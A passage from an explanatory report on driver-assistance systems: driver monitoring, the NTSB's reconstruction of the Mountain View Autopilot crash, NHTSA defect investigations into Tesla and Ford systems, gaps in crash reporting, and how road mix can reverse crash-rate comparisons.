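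A display that reported every doubtful moment would often report trouble for no reason, and drivers would learn to ignore it. The length of each report matters as well as the total time. A display that reports a problem 5% of the time could do so once an hour for three minutes or 60 times an hour for three seconds. A driver can respond to a three-minute report but can hardly respond to 60 short ones.

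### Driver monitoring

Cars can also monitor the driver. Older systems detect whether the driver's hands are applying force to the steering wheel, but not where the driver is looking. Newer ones use a camera to track the driver's head or eyes. If the driver seems inattentive, the car gives a warning, then a stronger one, and may then slow down or switch the assistance off.

Monitoring can help when a hazard develops slowly. Suppose a car travelling at 30 metres per second is 200 metres from a stationary vehicle when its driver looks away. With one second to react and braking at 8 metres per second squared, the car needs 86 metres to stop. If a warning makes the driver look up after three seconds, 110 metres remain and the car can stop in time. If the driver looks up after six seconds, 20 metres remain.

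Driver monitoring can do little about a steering error that takes the car out of its lane in one second, because even a fully attentive driver may react too late. It also cannot detect what went wrong in the experiment by Victor and colleagues. Their reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road and hands on the wheel, which are the usual measures of whether monitoring works, but more than a quarter of the drivers still crashed.

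Many products had not reached even that standard. In March 2024 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, rated the safeguards of 14 partial automation systems, including how well they monitored the driver and how they responded to inattention. It rated 11 poor, two marginal and one acceptable. The ratings assessed the design of the safeguards, not how many crashes they prevent, and manufacturers may have improved their systems since.

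Victor and colleagues concluded that designers should either build automation that does not rely on the driver or make it unmistakable that the driver has to act. One way to make this clear is to have the driver share the steering throughout. This gives up some of the convenience people buy the system for, but it keeps the driver in practice and makes unexpected wheel movements easier to notice.

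## Crash investigations and regulators' records

The 2018 Mountain View crash is the best-documented case on a public road of a steering error combining with an inattentive driver. The NTSB reconstructed the last ten seconds before the crash from the speed, steering angle and driver inputs stored on the car's memory card.

### The last ten seconds at Mountain View

The driver was on his way to work in the second lane from the left. The lane to his left was about to leave the highway, and the two lanes were separated by a paved wedge that began 192 metres before a concrete barrier and widened to 5.3 metres. Autopilot had been on for almost 19 minutes. The speed limit was 65 mph and he had set the cruise control to 75 mph, but a slower car 25 metres ahead held him to about 65 mph.

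| Time before impact | Distance left | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 10 to 6 s | | The Tesla followed the car ahead at 64 to 66 mph |
| 5.9 s | 171 m | Autopilot turned the steering wheel 5.6 degrees left, towards the wedge |
| 3.9 s | 114 m | The Tesla was fully inside the wedge, no longer detected a car ahead, and began to accelerate from 61.9 mph |
| 0 s | 0 m | It hit the cushion in front of the barrier at 70.8 mph |

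According to GlobalSpec's *Tesla crash*, about 3.5 seconds before impact the software was tracking the painted lines on both sides of the wedge, in effect treating it as a lane. The car it had been following stayed in the real lane, so the road ahead seemed clear and the cruise control sped up towards the 75 mph the driver had set. Cruise control normally does this on an empty lane, but here the acceleration raised the energy of the impact by about 30%.

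The NTSB could not establish exactly why Autopilot steered left. The line between the driver's lane and the wedge was worn, while the line on the far side of the wedge was easier to see. Tesla's engineers thought the software had probably lost its prediction of the lane for a moment, picked up the stronger line on the far side, or both. The sun was shining towards the camera, but the NTSB judged that it would have caused a person no more than discomfort and that the lines were readily visible. It therefore attributed the steering to limitations of the vision software. The worn line is a plausible trigger, but confirming it would have required running the same software on images with the line repainted.

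There is better evidence that the error was repeatable. In 15 days of recordings from the driver's commute, investigators found two similar swerves, on 27 February and 19 March, apparently at the same place. Both times his hands were on the wheel and he steered back within two seconds. After the second, he texted a friend that Autopilot "almost led me to hit the median again this morning". Tesla's service centre had installed new software on 12 March, between the two swerves, so the error seems to have persisted after the update. A further update, which changed the vision software, failed to reach the car 13 times before the crash, and the NTSB does not know whether it would have helped.

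On the day of the crash, the driver took no action. A game was open on his phone, and data use was consistent with playing it. At 61.9 mph, a driver who reacts in one second and brakes at 8 metres per second squared needs about 76 metres to stop. He had 114 metres left when the car began to accelerate, so an attentive driver could have stopped. In the attacks on openpilot, by contrast, the car left its lane in about a second.

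Autopilot's monitoring of the driver was too slow to help. It inferred attention from force on the steering wheel, and when following another car on a highway, it allowed three minutes without any force before the first warning. A car at 65 mph travels more than three miles in that time. Autopilot had warned the driver earlier in the trip, but it gave no warning in the final six seconds. The collision warning and emergency braking did not react either, because Tesla had designed them to detect vehicles. NHTSA's tests at the time used only vehicles as targets, at up to 45 mph.

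The road's damaged crash cushion mattered most for the outcome. Eleven days earlier, the driver of a Toyota Prius had entered the same wedge and hit the cushion at more than 75 mph. That driver survived, but the impact crushed the cushion, and California's authorities had not replaced it. The NTSB concluded that the Tesla driver would most likely have lived if they had replaced it. It did not blame the lack of diagonal stripes in the wedge, because Tesla said its software at the time would have ignored them.

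The NTSB's statement of probable cause cites both the driver's distraction and his overreliance on Autopilot, and lists the car's ineffective monitoring of him as a contributing factor. The steering error started the crash sequence, but the same error had happened on two earlier mornings without anyone being hurt.

### What NHTSA investigates

The NTSB explains individual crashes and makes recommendations. NHTSA looks for defects across a whole model range and can require a recall. It usually starts with a preliminary evaluation and moves to an engineering analysis if the evidence supports the concern. Four of its investigations are relevant to unintended behaviour, though their counts measure different things.

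| Subject | Opened | Cars covered | Reports | Crashes | Latest step in NHTSA's documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needless braking, Tesla | February 2022 | 695,000 | 25,900 | 0 | Closed, June 2026 |
| Stationary vehicles, Ford BlueCruise | April 2024 | 129,222 | 4 | 4 | Request for data, June 2025 |
| Poor visibility, Tesla Full Self-Driving | October 2024 | 2,410,002 | 9 | 9 | Engineering analysis, March 2026 |
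| Traffic violations, Tesla Full Self-Driving | October 2025 | 2,882,566 | 58 | 14 | Request for data, December 2025 |

The number of crashes does not determine the outcome of an investigation. NHTSA closed its investigation of Tesla's Actually Smart Summon, which drives a parked car to its owner, after finding about 100 minor crashes and no injuries, according to S&P Global AutoTechInsight's *NHTSA closes probe into Tesla Actually Smart Summon feature after software updates*.

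### Red lights and wrong lanes

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) handles city streets and junctions as well as highways, but it is still a Level 2 system. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) lists 58 incidents, 14 of them crashes, with 23 people injured and none killed.

In most reports, the car either went through a red light or entered a lane for oncoming traffic, for example during a turn or across a double yellow line. NHTSA had six reports from Tesla of crashes in which the car went through a red light, and in at least some of the incidents it had first come to a complete stop. Many of the drivers said they had no warning, according to PBS.

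Several of the red-light incidents happened at one intersection in Joppa, Maryland. As at Mountain View, repetition at one place makes driver error or chance less likely and gives engineers a problem they can reproduce. NHTSA understood that Tesla had since acted to fix the problem there, but did not describe what Tesla had changed. A fix for one intersection may leave the underlying weakness elsewhere.

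Tesla holds that the driver remains responsible while using FSD, which would make every traffic violation a failure of supervision. NHTSA is therefore examining whether FSD commits some violations so unexpectedly that the driver has no time to prevent them. A driver has very little time to react when, for example, the car pulls away from a stop at a red light.

By 3 December 2025 the number of complaints had risen from 44 to 62. In *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), NHTSA asked Tesla for a timeline of each crash, starting 30 seconds before the first violation. Tesla was to state what the software had detected, whether that conflicted with its map, what action the software had planned and what it had shown the driver. The answers could show whether a car had misread the light or had read it correctly and proceeded anyway. In June 2026 TechSpot reported in *NHTSA opens new Tesla crash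 probe after Model 3 slams into home* (2026) that a broad defect investigation of Tesla's system was still under way. NHTSA has not published a finding on the cause of the violations.

An earlier recall involved a violation that Tesla had designed. In early 2022 it recalled about 54,000 cars because a version of FSD could roll through all-way stops at up to 5.6 mph, though only when speed limits were low and it detected no moving vehicles, pedestrians or cyclists nearby. This was a bad design decision, not unintended behaviour, and Tesla could fix it by switching the function off. A network that occasionally runs red lights has no comparable switch, because nobody added that behaviour deliberately.

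### Braking for nothing

Complaints that Teslas braked on clear roads began to rise in November 2021. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) covers the investigation that followed. Drivers typically described losing 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds at highway speed, often in sunshine with shadows on the road. Most pressed the accelerator to override the braking. After removing duplicates, NHTSA counted about 25,900 reports, or one for every 27 cars.

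Tesla's data partly matched its mid-2021 change from radar and cameras to cameras alone. The change is a plausible cause of the braking, since radar could have confirmed that nothing was there, but NHTSA did not say that it was the cause. Shadows are common on sunny roads, so their presence when a car brakes is weak evidence that they caused the braking.

The agency closed the case in June 2026 because it had found no collisions and the cars had stayed in their lanes. Tesla had released two software updates to address the braking in early 2022, and incidents fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026. The updates probably contributed to the fall. Changes in publicity may have contributed too, because NHTSA noticed that complaints rose around events such as a recall and the opening of its own investigation. The two effects are hard to separate without the distance driven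 in each year. The agency added that closing the case was not a finding that no defect existed.

Earlier simulations suggested that needless braking could lead to rear-end crashes, but no collisions were identified in this large set of reports. That is good evidence that this kind of braking, which drivers quickly overrode, seldom caused a crash. It is weaker evidence about a car that brakes to a complete stop.

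### Ford BlueCruise and stationary cars

Designers can reduce needless braking by making the car ignore doubtful objects. According to NHTSA's *Collisions Involving Ford BlueCruise* (2025), Ford deliberately programmed its adaptive cruise control not to respond to stationary objects at 62 mph or above, because false detections are more likely at the long distances needed for stopping. At 75 mph, a car braking gently at 4 metres per second squared needs 140 metres to stop, so it has to identify a stationary vehicle from at least that far away.

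BlueCruise adds hands-free steering to that cruise control on approved roads. In early 2024, two Mustang Mach-E cars using it hit stationary vehicles at night. One was travelling at 74.7 mph in San Antonio, where one person died, and the other at 72.4 mph in Philadelphia, where two died. Neither the cars nor their drivers braked or steered to avoid the crash. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) reports that in both cases the vehicle ahead had swerved around the obstacle moments earlier, much as in the test-track study in which attentive drivers failed to react.

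The driver in San Antonio had been looking repeatedly at the car's central screen. The driver in Philadelphia was impaired, speeding and probably using a phone. Ford's camera monitored where they looked, but a brief glance at the road reset its timer, and it could not distinguish looking at the road from looking at a phone held in the same line of sight.

The Philadelphia crash happened in a work zone with a 45 mph limit. At that speed, the cruise control would not have been suppressing its response to stationary objects. The NTSB concluded that an earlier collision warning or a less severe impact would also have been more likely. Ford let drivers using BlueCruise set the speed up to 20 mph above the limit and switch off emergency braking, according to the NTSB (2026). The agency listed poor integration of speed control as a contributing cause of the Philadelphia crash. It also concluded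 that an updated version of BlueCruise would not have prevented the crashes, CBT News reports.

Ford calls BlueCruise "a convenience feature" designed to industry standards, according to Claims Journal's *NTSB Holding Hearing on Two Fatal Ford Hands-Free Crashes* (2026). *Ford BlueCruise Safety Issues 'Contributed' to Fatal Crashes* reports that the company has repeatedly said the system is not meant to avoid crashes. A spokesperson welcomed an investigation that had "found no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise", ArcaMax reports. A design can be unsafe in practice even without such defects or failures. The software ignored the stationary cars because Ford designed it to, which makes this a different problem from Autopilot's swerve.

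Many owners did not know about the limitation. NHTSA reviewed 32 crashes and 2,004 other reports involving BlueCruise and related Ford systems, and found a pattern of drivers who were surprised that the car had not slowed for a stopped or slow vehicle, some of whom had to brake hard. The agency moved the case to an engineering analysis in January 2025 and was still gathering data that June, including through its *Information Request ID EA25001-01* (2025).

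### When the camera cannot see

The third Tesla investigation concerns software that Tesla added to detect when glare, dust or similar conditions have degraded the view of the cameras FSD relies on, so that the car can warn the driver. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, one of them fatal, in which the software may have failed. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the warning came immediately before impact or not at all.

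Tesla began developing an improved monitor the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. According to Tesla's own analysis, the improvement might have affected three of the nine crashes. It would probably have made no difference in the other six, so the problem seems to go beyond a badly chosen threshold.

### China and Europe

Warning time was also an issue in a crash in China in March 2025. A Xiaomi SU7 was driving itself at 116 km/h on an expressway in Anhui province when it reached roadworks. By Xiaomi's account, the car warned of an obstacle and began to slow, the driver took over about a second later, and the car hit a concrete barrier within a few more seconds. Three people died. In September 2025 Xiaomi recalled about 117,000 cars for a software update because their highway assistance might not adequately recognise, warn of or handle some extreme situations. A limitation of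 the system was enough for a recall in China, whereas NHTSA was still analysing the limitation in Ford's system.

European cases are harder to compare. Under UN Regulation 171, which covers newer driver-assistance systems, manufacturers report serious incidents to the authority that approved the system. The regulation does not create a public list of individual crashes like the American one.

### Fatal crashes with redacted records

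American manufacturers must report a fatal crash to NHTSA if a Level 2 system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. NHTSA publishes the reports, but companies can ask it to withhold details as confidential business information. Tesla has routinely asked it to withhold the software version and the written account of the crash.

On 22 August 2026 a Tesla Model Y ran off the left side of Route 55 in Vineland, New Jersey, crossed the grass median, hit a tree and struck an oncoming SUV, killing its driver. Police said the Tesla's driver had lost control. *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026) matched the crash to a filing in which Tesla listed its driver assistance as "Verified Engaged". In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reported three further cases, also from redacted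 filings.

The disclosures matter because public accounts of the Vineland crash had not mentioned driver assistance. But the published data do not show whether the software or the driver steered the car off the road, or whether the driver took over too late from a car already leaving its lane. They also do not show whether the system was Autopilot or FSD.

A crash in Katy, Texas, on 19 June 2026 shows that the status can be misleading. A Tesla Model 3 drove into a house and killed a 76-year-old woman. The driver told sheriff's deputies that he had been using driver assistance. Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI software, replied that the driver had pressed the accelerator. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* reports that the NTSB found in July that he had pressed it all the way down, which overrode the system. Campbell (2026), in *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla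 driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash*, reports the same finding but identifies the system as Full Self-Driving, not Autopilot.

Because of the 30-second window, manufacturers must report some crashes that happen after the driver has switched the system off and is driving by hand. At 65 mph a car covers more than half a mile in that time. A shorter window would miss crashes in which the system created the danger and the driver took over just before impact. The wide window is sensible for collecting cases, but the total is not a count of crashes caused by software.

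Courts may divide responsibility differently from investigators. PBS reports that in August 2025 a Miami jury found Tesla partly responsible for a death in a 2019 Autopilot crash and awarded more than $240 million. Tesla said it would appeal.

### Crashes that never reach the records

Manufacturers can report only the crashes they know about, and no federal rule requires Level 2 systems to record data in a crash. The NTSB found that Ford's remote data collection did not transmit direct signs of a crash, such as an airbag firing. It also found that manufacturers differed in how many incidents they reported and in the sources they learned of them from. It concluded that NHTSA's data are probably incomplete.

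Tesla collects far more data from its cars, but it told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from consistently identifying all crashes with FSD engaged. The agency believes this may have led to under-reporting for part of the period it studied. A company with well-connected cars can therefore look worse than one that rarely learns of its crashes, and a company's crash total can rise because its records have improved.

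Complaints are also selective because a driver who prevents a crash may never report it. Investigators learned of the first two swerves at Mountain View, for example, only because the third was fatal. Publicity then prompts owners to report events they would otherwise have forgotten. These biases matter little when an investigator is looking for a failure that can be reproduced, but they make reports per car sold an unreliable way to compare manufacturers.

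### Safety statistics and a comparison that reverses

Tesla responds to its critics mainly by citing crash rates. For the third quarter of 2025, it reported one crash for every 6.36 million miles driven with Autopilot, and one for every 993,000 miles in Teslas driven without it. It gave the American average as about one for every 702,000 miles. Tesla counts a crash as an Autopilot crash if the system was on within five seconds before impact, which answers the objection that crashes might go uncounted when Autopilot switches off at the last moment.

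Tesla's comparison of Autopilot's crash rate with the national rate has more serious weaknesses. Drivers use Autopilot mostly on highways, which have fewer crashes per mile than city streets. Tesla counts crashes in which an airbag or similar restraint deployed, while the national figure includes milder crashes that police recorded. Tesla's cars are also newer than average, and their owners differ from drivers as a whole. Noah Goodall, a transport researcher in Virginia, adjusted some of Tesla's earlier figures for road type and driver age, and most of the apparent advantage disappeared.

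Road type alone can reverse such a comparison. In a hypothetical example, drivers cover 100 million miles with an assistance system and 100 million without it.

| Road | Miles with system | Crashes | Per million miles | Miles without | Crashes | Per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 90 million | 54 | 0.6 | 30 million | 15 | 0.5 |
| City | 10 million | 24 | 2.4 | 70 million | 140 | 2.0 |
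| Total | 100 million | 78 | 0.78 | 100 million | 155 | 1.55 |

Overall, the crash rate with the system is half the rate without it. On highways it is 20% higher, and in cities it is also 20% higher. The system looks safer only because drivers switch it on where crashes are rare. If they used it on the same mix of roads as they drive by hand, its rate would be

0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 2.4 = 1.86

crashes per million miles, compared with 1.55.

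The example shows that Autopilot could be less safe than manual driving on every type of road and still produce Tesla's totals. It does not show that Autopilot is less safe, because different highway and city figures could produce the same totals even if Autopilot had a real benefit. Adjusting for road type would also not account for other differences, such as weather, or for drivers' habit of taking over when conditions get difficult, which means some of the hardest miles are counted as manual driving.

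To make the adjustment, an analyst needs crash counts and mileage for each type of road, with the system on and off. In its December 2025 letter, NHTSA asked Tesla for monthly mileage with FSD engaged and not engaged, but that request did not include a breakdown by road type.
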